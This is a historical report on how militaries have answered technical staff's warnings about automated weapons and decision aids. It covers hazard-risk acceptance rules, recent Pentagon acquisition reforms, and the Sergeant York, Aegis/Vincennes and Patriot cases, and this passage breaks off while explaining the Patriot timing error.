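# Engineers' Warnings About Automated Weapons and Military Decision Aids: How Defense Acquisition Has Answered Them

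## Who can warn and who decides in a weapons program

Defense acquisition is the process by which a military decides what equipment it needs, pays companies to design and build it, tests it and gives it to troops. Since the 1970s, militaries have acquired a growing number of automated weapons and computerized decision aids this way. Engineers, testers and human-factors specialists (people who study how operators use machines) have often warned that a system was unfit to field or would fail in a known way. The documented cases include the US Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, the US Navy's Aegis air-defense system, the Army's Patriot missile system, the Royal Air Force's Chinook helicopters and the first large purchases of AI by the US Department of Defense. This report uses "the Pentagon" for the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

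A warning here is a statement by technical staff, made before the harm or decision it concerns, that a system has a specific fault or is unfit for a specific use. An organization hears a warning when someone with the power to change the system answers it on its merits. It dismisses a warning when it gives no answer, reclassifies the fault as minor or removes the person who raised it. The outcome depends a good deal on who receives the warning and how far along the program is.

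### From requirement to fielding

A weapons program begins when a sponsor, usually one of the armed services, writes a requirement that states what the system must do and how well. Until January 2026, the Pentagon reviewed requirements through a process called JCIDS. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the replacement of JCIDS to January 15. According to AFACPO, an Air Force acquisition office, the new process focuses on operational problems that the services share and on the needs of combatant commands. The requirement matters to anyone who later reports a fault, because the contractor builds and tests the system against it.

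A program office led by a program manager (PM) then takes over. This government team manages the weapon's cost, schedule and performance, and signs the main contract with a prime contractor, the company that designs and builds the system. Inside the program office, a lead systems engineer is responsible for safety, reliability and human-systems integration, the work of checking that people can operate a system as designed. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the Department of Defense instruction that sets out these duties, repeatedly uses the phrase "working for the PM" when assigning them. The specialists who look for hazards therefore report to the official who must also deliver on time and within budget.

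GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985), an audit for the US Senate, describes two kinds of testing. Developmental tests check that a design meets its technical specification, and the agency developing the weapon normally runs them. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system in conditions meant to resemble combat, and a separate agency of the same service runs the tests. In 1983 Congress created an office above the services, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It reports to Congress on each major program before the Pentagon decides whether to go beyond low-rate production.

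The user representative is a command that speaks for the units that will operate the system. A senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program can move from one phase to the next.

### One fault report, step by step

Imagine a truck-mounted gun that shoots down drones. Its software labels each aircraft on the radar as friendly or hostile. An engineer at the prime contractor notices in the laboratory that the software sometimes swaps the labels of two aircraft for a few seconds when they cross paths.

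The engineer tells a supervisor. The fault might take a few days to repair at this stage, but the supervisor might not pass the report on. If nobody wrote a requirement about crossing aircraft, the software can pass every test in the contract with the fault still in it, and the supervisor can truthfully record that it meets specification. *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* about software in military accidents, makes a similar point about displays, that software can meet all its technical requirements and still fail its users.

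If the supervisor does send the report on, someone in the program office has to decide what kind of problem it is. Pentagon rules call for both a failure-reporting system, for reliability, and a hazard tracking system, for safety. If the label swap goes into the failure-reporting system, it is one software defect among many and waits for a later release. Entering it in the hazard tracking system means it needs a risk estimate, a plan to reduce that risk, and a signature accepting whatever risk remains. The contractor and the government both have access to the hazard tracking system, so the contractor can at least check whether the entry is still there.

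A report that the gun misses its targets would fit the hazard system less well. The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness or damage. Poor aim is primarily a question of effectiveness, which is the testers' responsibility. Some of the best-known warnings about weapons were about effectiveness, so the safety rules alone would not have covered them.

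Once the label swap counts as a hazard, the program has to choose a remedy. MIL-STD-882E ranks the options by how well they work:

1. Choose a design that removes the hazard, such as a tracking method that cannot swap labels.
2. Change the design so that the accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add an engineered feature, such as a lock that stops the gun from firing just after two tracks cross.
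4. Add a warning device, such as an alert on the screen.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a page in the manual that tells crews to check the label twice.

The fifth option, training and procedures, needs no new code. It treats a software fault as a training issue, so a later accident looks like the crew's failure. The standard says that relying on training and procedures alone "should be avoided" where an accident could kill or maim, but that wording still allows a program manager to do it. The standard also says that no amount of training can move a hazard into the "eliminated" category.

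Testers may find the fault again. A developmental test that flies one drone at a time will miss it, but soldiers at a console with several aircraft overhead are more likely to catch it. By then, production may already have begun. In 1985, GAO examined five weapons whose production had overlapped with development, including the F/A-18 fighter, the B-1B bomber and an air-launched cruise missile. All five entered production before operational tests had produced the results critical to judging how they would perform, although the Pentagon had planned to have those results first. Officials replied that they had gone ahead because of cost and urgency, and that in almost every case they had limited the production rate so they could consider the results before approving full production.

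Findings can also disappear before they reach Congress. The same auditors compared test results with the data sheets that the Pentagon sent to Congress each year. The sheet for the cruise missile described launches as partial successes when the missiles had crashed.

### Signing for the risk that remains

If the program does not fully fix the label swap, a named official must sign a decision to field the system with a known hazard. This is called residual risk acceptance. Under MIL-STD-882E, the program first grades the severity of the worst credible accident. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers a lost working day or a loss of at least $100,000, and "negligible" covers anything less.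 Separate criteria cover environmental damage. The program then grades how likely the accident is over the life of the item, and the two grades together determine the risk level.

| Likelihood of the accident | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
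| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (generally under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The 2020 instruction specifies who may accept each level of risk. Only the component acquisition executive, a service's top acquisition official, or that official's Pentagon-wide superior may accept a high risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, may accept serious risks, and the program manager may accept medium and low ones. Before an official accepts a high or serious risk, the user representative, who must be of equal rank, must formally agree.

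The likelihood grade therefore determines who hears about the hazard. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is a catastrophic accident under any reading of the table. If the assessors call that accident "occasional", the decision goes to the top of the service. If they call it "remote", it goes one level above the program manager, and if "improbable", the program manager can sign alone, without the users' formal agreement. The lead engineer, who works for the program manager, makes this estimate. Under the standard, a program should preferably use measured failure rates, but one that has none may use a judgment in words, and new weapons seldom have a long record of failures.

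A 2012 briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) explained that an official's signature accepting a risk is valid only for one configuration of the system, used in a given way and environment. It also said that officials must accept the risk as it stands on the day of fielding, which may be higher than the level the program hopes to reach once all the fixes are in. If later accidents or user complaints show that the risk is higher than people thought, an official must accept it again. This new acceptance depends on a crew recognizing the swapped label as a fault and someone above them passing the complaint back to the engineers.

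For software, MIL-STD-882E also grades each function by its autonomy and its authority over the system, and the grade determines how much analysis and testing the function needs. By 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in the 2012 standard, according to a later NDIA briefing, which described a revision as possible if two other bodies backed it.

### Why a late fault costs more

The cost of acting on a warning depends heavily on how the contractor develops the software. In waterfall development, programmers work through fixed stages (requirements, design, coding, testing, and deployment) and get users' comments mostly at the end. In iterative development, they build in short cycles and get users' comments in each one.

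Each stage of a waterfall process builds on the one before it, so an error takes more work to fix the later it is found. If someone notices the label swap while the requirement is still a draft, they only have to change a sentence. Once the design is complete, engineers must rewrite the tracking software and everything that depends on it, then repeat the tests. After fielding, the army must also update every truck, reprint the manuals and retrain the crews, perhaps while the guns are in use. In a real case, the F/A-18, GAO found that operational tests held after the production decision revealed problems that required expensive retrofits.

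*Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety came during concept development, the earliest step. Operators see the product long after those decisions. The article also quotes John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, on an early Patriot control panel that his user tests had shown to be error-prone. The Army fielded it because, Hawley said, "they had already spent all this money on it".

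Iterative development has limits. Users cannot foresee every situation in which they will use a system, and changing commercial off-the-shelf software to suit military operators may cost too much. Prime contractors that hold large waterfall contracts also have little reason to give them up. Short cycles complicate safety approval, because each new build changes the configuration an official approved. Still, a program that expects to change its software every few weeks can answer a warning far more cheaply than one that froze its design years earlier. The 2020 instruction encourages program managers to consider the iterative approach, and in March 2025 the Pentagon made its software acquisition pathway the preferred route for software in both weapons and business systems.

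### Changes to the path in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Pentagon began a larger reorganization. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive offices, with authority running directly from the program manager to the new executive (Lopez 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force gave all its program executive officers the new title on July 4, 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*. DAU's log, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, lists no change to the 2020 instruction on who accepts which risk, so serious risks in the Air Force presumably now go to the retitled officials.

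The new executives have more power over the people who might warn them. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, they directly supervise specialists in testing and systems engineering. Technical experts, including those with formal authority to certify a design, are to be "supervised and rated by the program leaders they support". The strategy also plans rewards for program managers who take risks that succeed. It argues that too many certifying officials, some without enough expertise, had caused delays and cost overruns, and that speed must not reduce technical quality.

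An engineer who works close to a powerful executive can get a fault fixed quickly, because that executive can move money and change requirements without asking several other offices. But the same executive now writes the engineer's appraisal, which is a problem when the executive would rather not hear about the fault. The 2020 instruction already put the lead engineer in that position, and the strategy extends it to experts who used to work further from the executive.

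Outside checks have weakened over the same period. The strategy calls for less test oversight and returns most of it to the services. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a GAO finding that, after workforce cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. If nobody documented a shortfall, no official knowingly accepted it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 3, 2026) added that the services' reforms of requirements and portfolio management risked missing their goals.

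### Questions for each case, and two limits of the record

After an accident it is easy to find a memo that seems to have predicted it. Seven questions help to separate a real warning from hindsight:

- What did people know about the fault at the time?
- Who knew it?
- When did they say so?
- Whom did they tell?
- What answer came back?
- What would it have cost to act, in money, delay or lost protection?
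- Did the harm come from the fault they had warned about, or from something else?

Investigators often skip the last two. A commander who fields a flawed air-defense system while enemy missiles are landing may be making a reasonable choice. When a program office has ignored a warning about one fault, a different fault may have caused the deaths that followed.

Warnings that proved wrong are seldom written up, because no accident follows and no one holds an inquiry. Warnings that a program quietly acted on are recorded almost as rarely. The known cases can show in detail how a correct warning failed to get through, but not how often warnings are correct or how many false alarms a program manager has to sort through to find a warning that matters.

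The other limit is secrecy, because test results, software details and risk acceptances for weapons are often classified. Much of what is public came out years after the event, through lawsuits, inquiries or congressional pressure. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported on August 31 that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing. Outsiders may not learn what testers found about weapons that enter service from now on unless someone leaks the results or Congress publishes them.

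## Sergeant York and Aegis: warnings from designers and testers in the 1980s

In 1976 OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's independent test organization, predicted that the new F/A-18 fighter program "would move ahead whether proper testing had been accomplished or not". A year later it advised against any major purchase of a carrier aircraft before an operational test aboard a carrier at sea. In March 1980 it told the Chief of Naval Operations that the F/A-18 was still too immature for a valid assessment. The Pentagon approved a first batch of 25 anyway, and in June 1981 it authorized full production of the fighter version, although the carrier test had still not been done.

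All five weapons in GAO's 1985 audit, including the F/A-18, entered production before testers had the most important results. The Pentagon told the auditors that encouraging developmental tests had reduced the F/A-18's risk to an acceptable level. But those tests could not show whether the aircraft would work when a squadron used it at sea, which was OPTEVFOR's question.

Congress could refuse to fund a weapon, as it once did with HARM, a missile that homes on enemy radars. For fiscal year 1980, the House Appropriations Committee declined to buy 80 of the missiles because it thought the test results too thin and the deadline artificial. The next year it released the money on condition that the Secretary of Defense first certify, from test results, that the missile was ready. He did so in December 1980. By then 13 of 18 developmental firings had succeeded, but OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational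 test force, had done little more than observe them.

That kind of pressure works only if Congress knows what the testers found. GAO checked eight data sheets that Congress received in early 1984, and all eight omitted or misrepresented something important. The sheet on the Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, did not mention that the Chief of Naval Operations had suspended its operational tests in 1982 and again in 1983.

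In the Navy and the Air Force, the independent test agencies, rather than program managers, wrote the first drafts of these sections. GAO found most of the problems already in those drafts, and the officials who reviewed them changed little. The testers had left their own warnings out of the document most likely to reach someone with the power to act. GAO suggested that vague instructions might be one reason.

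### What the test director may and may not do

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because members believed that the services were not testing weapons thoroughly or realistically, and that Congress was not getting complete and accurate results. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) describes the new director's duties under the law. The director advises the Secretary of Defense on operational testing, sets policy for it across the Pentagon and reviews the services' tests. The director also sends Congress an annual report and, before each major weapon enters full production, a report on whether its tests were adequate and whether they confirm that it is effective and suitable for combat. The director must also answer Congress's questions.

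The director cannot stop a purchase. The law requires only a report, although Time magazine described the office as having to approve any large purchase of a new weapon. In a draft of its 1985 audit, GAO proposed that the director justify to Congress any decision to start production without enough test results. The Pentagon objected that its own decision makers must judge when a risk is acceptable and also weigh urgency and cost. GAO then asked only that Congress receive the director's views. The office's influence therefore depends on how frank its reports are and whether anyone acts on them.

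The office, which the Pentagon cut back in 2025, had no permanent director until April 1985 and was short of staff for its first few years. In March 1987 GAO reported that the office's staff seldom watched tests in person and relied mainly on the services' own reports, doing little to check the underlying data. The office's officials agreed that this needed attention and blamed it partly on the staff shortage.

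### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a pair of radar-guided 40 mm guns on a tank chassis, built by Ford Aerospace to protect armored units from aircraft and helicopters. In an unusual approach to procurement, the Army wrote general performance requirements, left the design to the contractor and kept what it called a "hands-off" policy during development. Because many of the parts were already in service elsewhere, the Army expected to field the gun sooner and more cheaply than a conventional program would, and it planned for only limited operational testing before production.

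GAO objected to that reasoning in a series of reports that began in January 1980. It argued that proven parts still have to work together, and that only a test of the whole gun could show that they did. In two of them, it concluded that production should wait until the gun had been tested enough for reliability and for whether the Army could keep it supplied and repaired.

The tests that followed gave the Army little information on which to base a decision. In late 1981 it ran a short "check test", part developmental and part operational, which the Pentagon took as evidence that the gun had the potential to be effective. The Army was to fix the faults it found and verify the fixes in a later test, but that test did not show that all the faults had been fixed, because the Army had too few prototypes, no spare parts and not enough time. In May 1982 the prototype that the contractor delivered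 for reliability testing was so poor that the Army abandoned the tests. The Army decided to begin production that same month.

The Army released the complete operational results of the 1981 test only after that decision. In September 1984 the Pentagon's inspector general told a Senate committee that the Army had also presented the developmental results questionably, using selective analysis and overly optimistic assumptions about performance. Another operational test that year found more shortcomings, although it was limited and had no trained troops, support equipment or spares.

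The Pentagon and the Army defended the gun. They said that it met most of its specifications, that they had identified remedies for its faults, that the troops urgently needed a new air-defense gun and that delay would cost money. The contract also made the builder responsible for various repairs. Officials said that some of the failed prototype's subsystems were close to wearing out after two and a half years of constant testing, and that the prototype lacked features planned for the production model. That is a reasonable excuse for the prototype, but it also means that nobody had tested the gun the Army was buying.

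In January 1983 GAO asked for a formal assessment of the gun before the Army took up its second option to buy more. It wanted someone to be accountable for the result. The Pentagon declined, saying the Army assessed the program continuously.

In August 1985, after another round of tests that spring, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York. He said the improvements still available were not worth their cost. By then the program had spent about $1.8 billion.

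The Sergeant York is the decade's clearest case of officials heeding a warning. The Pentagon had answered even the early warnings with reasons, admitted some of the shortcomings and decided to take the risk, so it is hard to say it dismissed them. Weinberger had fuller results from the whole gun than officials had in 1982, and auditors had spent five years asking for such results. When he canceled the gun, armored units had to keep the older guns it was meant to replace.

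### How Aegis tracks, classifies and displays aircraft

The Navy designed Aegis to defend its ships against a mass attack by Soviet bombers firing many missiles at once. On earlier ships, a separate radar called a director had to stay pointed at each target until the defending missile hit it. According to *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*, by the naval historian Norman Friedman for Defense Media Network, a ship could carry at most about six directors and rarely had that many. An attacker could overwhelm a ship's defenses by sending more missiles than it had directors.

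Aegis uses a radar whose beam a computer steers electronically. Unlike the beam of a rotating antenna, it can go back to look again at something it has just passed, so one radar both searches the sky and returns every so often to each object it has found. The computer joins the repeated sightings of each object into a numbered track, and the tracks together form what navies call the tactical picture. The same computer can then work out which missile could be used against which target.

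A radar echo does not show whose aircraft produced it. The ship therefore also sends a radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. A Mode II reply comes from a military aircraft, while airliners use Mode III. Aegis uses such information to help classify each target automatically, and the crew in the ship's combat information center see the results on their consoles.

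In 1988 those consoles showed the aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction mentally, on a scratch pad or with a calculator.

### Jaffe's argument with RCA

RCA won the main Aegis contract in 1969. In the mid-1970s one of its systems engineers, Matt Jaffe, pressed for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and few others working on the software had used such equipment under stress. In a March 2023 interview for *Machine Failing*, he recalled "literally screaming at my boss" and asking why RCA did not fire him if it would not listen to the experience it had hired him for.

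RCA's managers gave several reasons for refusing, and Jaffe accepts that some were valid. The screen had little room, and more information might overload the operator. The radar beam was tall enough to make calculations of climb or descent less reliable. His supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

Jaffe thought the last reason pointed to the real problem. The Navy officers who spoke for the users were senior members of the project team who had not operated these systems. RCA wrote a requirements document and sent it to the Navy, and the two then met once, for a few hours. The military software standard that governed the work limited how far designers and users could revise the first specification together. Jaffe got an answer on the merits from someone who could have changed the design or at least asked the Navy to change it, but nobody seems to have asked the crews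 who would have to read the screen in battle.

An engineer with a strong case might have been able to take it to Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who ran the Aegis program. Meyer regularly went around RCA's management to talk to the people doing the work, according to Hone, Smith and Easton in *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 2*. He also hired outside experts to review the company's technical practices. But in Jaffe's account, the argument seems to have ended with the supervisor.

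*Machine Failing* bases its account of this warning on Jaffe's own memory, almost fifty years later, of an argument that the shootdown has since made important. It cites no memo from the time. In May 1989 Peter Neumann summarized comments by Jaffe on the design of Aegis in the RISKS forum, an online digest about computer failures that Neumann moderated. A reply in the next issue, RISKS Digest (1989), discusses identification codes and the crew's behavior but does not mention the refused indicator. The reply shows that Jaffe was talking about the design within a year of the shootdown, which gives his account some support, but it is not evidence of the argument with his boss. The engineering magazine *Aerospace America* separately reported in 1989 that the display lacked the indicator.

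### Doubts about the whole system

Other critics doubted Aegis much more broadly. When the first Aegis cruiser, the *Ticonderoga*, went to sea in the early 1980s, simpler air-defense systems had not worked entirely well, and these critics thought this very expensive one went well beyond what was practical or useful. In June 1983 GAO warned that the Navy would deploy Aegis without fully proving it under realistic combat conditions, partly because the United States had no equipment to imitate some of the enemy weapons Aegis would face.

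That summer Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican who often criticized expensive weapons, alleged that Aegis had failed its operational evaluation in April. The Chief of Naval Operations admitted that the software had failed at times during the trials and promised more tests in September. After those tests, Navy Secretary John Lehman wrote to Smith that Aegis was "the most carefully tested combat system ever built".

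The Navy's own testers, OPTEVFOR, had been more cautious. In the April trials they had put the ship through simulated air, surface and submarine attacks and fired missiles at targets. Their June 1983 report still rated Aegis potentially effective, but added that the Navy had not completely resolved problems found in 1981, including the performance of the computer programs. GAO found that the data sheet Congress received early the next year included the rating but left out the unresolved problems. The data sheet also gave results from the 1981 air-defense tests only for the less severe environments.

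In February 1984, around the time that sheet reached Congress, Senator Charles Grassley questioned Lehman about the cruiser's performance, and Lehman accused him of grandstanding. A week later *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon's head of research and engineering had told the Secretary of Defense that Aegis had serious design problems. Lehman conceded to reporters that Aegis's record of missile kills was "not that impressive".

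Lehman also privately ordered a "fully challenging test series", which the *Ticonderoga* carried out near Puerto Rico in late April 1984. The Navy publicly praised the results, but Lehman had put the Aegis program office in charge of the tests, and it had every reason to want a good result. Hone and colleagues mention a published letter from an officer who said that a light plane had approached the ship undetected off Beirut. They conclude that the question of Aegis's performance was left "somewhat unresolved".

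### GAO's second look, in 1988

In June 1987 Denny Smith and three other members of Congress asked GAO to examine the testing that DOT&E oversaw. The auditors chose six weapons, including the version of Aegis for the new DDG-51 destroyer. They did their fieldwork between September 1987 and March 1988 and published their report on July 26, 1988. The fieldwork ended more than three months before the shootdown, so the disaster cannot have shaped what they found.

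In all six cases, GAO found significant problems with how hard the tests pushed the equipment and with the testers' tactics. Four cases involved unusually skilled or experienced operators, whom the auditors called "golden crews". Some targets were slower, hotter or less maneuverable than real ones would be. In every case, the service test agencies' conclusions went beyond their evidence or lacked necessary qualifications. GAO accepted that safety, time and money made some limits unavoidable, but saw no reason not to report them fully.

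GAO's auditors listed many limitations of the Aegis testing at RCA's site in Moorestown, New Jersey. The site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one the Navy would field. *Machine Failing* quotes another of GAO's criticisms, that crews could "deduce the general direction, timing, and type of the test threats". Attacks came only from a predictable area, and when an aircraft left the test area, the crew knew something was about to happen.

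These criticisms were about whether Aegis could defeat an enemy attack, not whether a crew might mistake an airliner for a fighter, and GAO had examined a destroyer's system rather than the cruiser that fired. They are still relevant, because a crew that always knows an attack is coming gets little practice in deciding whether an unknown aircraft is attacking.

GAO's audit found no sign that DOT&E had affected three of the six production decisions, beyond supporting them. DOT&E had no opportunity to affect a fourth, and in the other two its influence was indistinguishable from that of other offices or "more apparent than real". During a test of the Army's Aquila drone, a contractor's technician walked into the crew area and advised the crew mid-mission, although DOT&E was monitoring the test on site and its director had promised Congress that nothing like this would happen again.

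Every DOT&E report to Congress that GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently made the weapons and their tests look better than they were. Congress had created the office five years earlier to get frank reports, but it was still receiving much the same kind of summary as before. In testimony on September 14, 1988, GAO added that the Pentagon had often changed test plans after approving them, in ways that made the tests less realistic and favored the weapon. GAO did not conclude that the office was useless. Its study had no comparable tests from before 1983, so it could not measure whether testing had improved, and the weapons it chose had reached full production while the office was still new.

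### The *Vincennes*, July 3, 1988

The *Vincennes* was an Aegis cruiser in the US force that had been escorting American-flagged tankers through the Persian Gulf since the spring of 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so every captain in the Gulf knew that waiting too long could get sailors killed.

Chiu (1990), in *The Instructive Tragedy of the Airbus*, gives the times for that morning. At 10:10 Iranian gunboats fired on an American helicopter, which returned to the *Vincennes*. At 10:42 the cruiser and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, opened fire on the gunboats. The *Vincennes* was then inside Iranian territorial waters. At 10:47, during this fight, its radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing over the Strait of Hormuz.

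Steve Philipson, who had read the declassified Navy investigation, wrote from memory in the RISKS Digest that the ship's first identification signal drew a misleading Mode II military reply, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used before. The reply probably came from an F-14 on the ground at the airport, whose signal traveled unusually far because of atmospheric conditions. The operator had left the system set to receive replies from the airport while the airliner flew away from it. Later signals drew only Mode III replies, each with the current altitude, but the crew now had a reason to think the aircraft was a fighter.

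The airliner was transmitting the code of a commercial flight, as an article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes. American ships radioed warnings, but the Navy later said that only one was so clear that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for another aircraft. The frigate *Sides* sent that warning 40 seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing. According to Philipson, a junior officer nevertheless called out several times that it was descending and accelerating, as it would in an attack. A more senior officer, whose own console showed the altitude, passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking it. Rogers thought several people were reporting a descent, but they were all repeating the same officer. At least one other officer said "possible com-air", meaning a commercial airliner, but could not get anyone to take it seriously.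 Meanwhile the ship was turning hard, small-arms fire was hitting the hull and people were shouting over crowded intercom lines.

The *Vincennes* fired two missiles. At 10:54 they destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

### Why the crew reported a descent

The Navy's official investigation, known as the Fogarty report after the officer who led it, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and blamed human error under stress. The investigators thought the crew, expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that expectation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". US Deadly Events' *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655* quotes the letter in which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, forwarded the findings and called the shootdown an accident with several contributing factors.

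Richard Pew, who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association on September 14, 1988, thought the inquiry should look back to the system's design. He said that designers decide what to automate when they lay out a system's basic structure, and that they need better ways to study at that stage how people will work with it. His testimony did not excuse the crew of the *Vincennes*, but it meant that the designers' decisions mattered too.

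In 1992 Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, offered a more specific explanation in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The *Vincennes* had given the airliner track number 4474, while the *Sides* had given it 4131. When Aegis recognized that the two tracks were one aircraft, it seems to have kept 4131 automatically. On this account, 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Moments later someone on the *Vincennes* asked for an update on 4474, meaning the airliner. Anyone who looked up that number would have found the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

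*Machine Failing* treats this as possible but unproven. It reports that Dotterway also considered whether an operator had misread the falling range as a falling altitude. The airliner was climbing as it flew toward the ship. In either case, Dotterway blamed the interface for giving the crew too much information and making it awkward to read, and argued against scenario fulfillment as the main cause.

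The 153-page Fogarty report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The count is suggestive, though any inquiry into a ship's actions will name its captain often. The more serious gap is that the investigators focused on the crew and so had no occasion to find out whether someone at RCA had foreseen trouble with the altitude display.

Some observers thought the main problem was where the cruiser was operating, not the crew or the display. Spencer (1988), writing in the RISKS forum four days after the shootdown, argued that anyone who wants to survive in a war zone will lean toward shooting first, and that an airliner flying through one cannot expect to be safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *From the Monitor Archives* points out that the Navy had designed the Aegis radar for all-out war, while the Gulf was half at war and half at peace, with many harmless aircraft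 on the screen. Philipson suggested that a system like Aegis might not be usable where civilian aircraft mix with fighting ships. If so, keeping the cruiser away from a busy airport or out of a gunboat battle would have helped more than a better altitude display.

The crew made errors that better-designed consoles would have made less likely. The senior officer's failure to check the altitude was a human mistake that no interface forced. But if Dotterway's account of the track numbers is right, Aegis also reused a number during an engagement without alerting the people using it, which would be a design flaw.

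### Would the missing indicator have saved the airliner?

Suppose that RCA had given Jaffe what he asked for. How much it would have helped depends on why the officer reported a descent.

If the officer was reading range as altitude, the indicator might well have prevented the mistake, because a falling number next to a clear sign of a climb would have looked wrong. If instead the officer saw an attack because he expected one, the indicator would have helped less, since someone who can misread a plain number can also misread a symbol. Even then, the senior officer could have seen the climb at a glance, and whoever was saying "possible com-air" could have pointed to the indicator.

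The track-number explanation gives much less support to Jaffe's idea. An indicator attached to number 4474 would have accurately shown the descent of the wrong aircraft, and might have made the crew more certain. In that case, they needed an alert that the number had been reassigned.

RCA's objection about the width of the radar beam is weaker in this case than it sounds, because the airliner's transponder reported its altitude with each reply. The computer could in principle have calculated the climb from those reports without measuring height by radar. The objections about space and overload are harder to dismiss, because later analysts thought the crew already had too much to read.

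A correct altitude report would also have left the other reasons for suspicion. The crew had the old F-14 code, and they were getting no answer on the radio. They also believed the aircraft was outside its normal airway, because their displays showed the airway several miles from its true position. But a report that the aircraft was climbing would have removed the strongest sign of an attack, and in Philipson's account Rogers decided to fire because of reports that it was descending and accelerating. The indicator would probably have improved the airliner's chances, but the evidence cannot show that it would have saved the plane.

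Jaffe's warning at least identified a real weakness when it was still easy to fix. In the mid-1970s, the change required some screen space and some code in a program that RCA was still writing. Several of the explanations for the false report involve the task he wanted to make easier, telling whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### How the early doubts about Aegis fared

Aegis proved practical, though its critics had thought it never would. Thirty years after it first went to sea on the *Ticonderoga*, it was the US Navy's standard air-defense system, and Defense Media Network lists five allies whose navies had adopted it: Australia, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Spain. Most of the simpler, cheaper systems it once competed with were gone. The US Navy had also extended it to shoot at ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Three decades of purchases and upgrades are strong evidence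 that Aegis basically works, but they do not prove that it performs well in combat.

The Navy received broad criticism of Aegis and narrower complaints about its software and testing at about the same time, often from the same people. In public it answered both together by insisting that Aegis worked. A program manager who accepted the broadest criticism in 1983 would have cancelled a useful system. To address the narrower complaints, the Navy would have had to spend time and money on software faults that its own chief admitted and on more realistic tests, which GAO was still asking for five years later.

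That confidence outlasted the *Vincennes* shootdown. In February 1989, less than eight months later, *Aviation Week* reported that a rear admiral in charge of antisubmarine warfare had lamented that his field had no panacea "like Aegis is to air defense". Spencer sent the remark to the RISKS forum and called its view of Aegis "interesting".

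## The Patriot clock error at Dhahran, 1991

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot program office received data showing that the missile system tracked targets less accurately the longer its computer ran. The office believed the data, found the fault and released corrected software five days later. The software reached Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, on February 26. The evening before, a Patriot battery there had failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

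The main account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for a House subcommittee. The auditors interviewed the officials who maintained the software, examined the machine instructions that caused the error and redid the key calculations.

### How Patriot followed a Scud

The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery was supposed to move often and run for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place around airfields, ports and cities, and their targets were ballistic missiles falling at five or six times the speed of sound.

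Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam for anything that resembled a Scud. When it detected one, the computer predicted where the object would be at the radar's next look and processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud, and Patriot could then fire. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer filtered out the real echo and the battery had no target.

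The prediction depended on the Scud's velocity and the time since the last detection. Any error in the time therefore moved the gate, and moved it further for faster targets.

### One tenth of a second in 24 bits

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, the digits of one tenth (0.000110011001100...) never end, just as the digits of one third never end in decimal. Patriot's registers, which held numbers during arithmetic, had only 24 bits, so the stored value of one tenth kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest.

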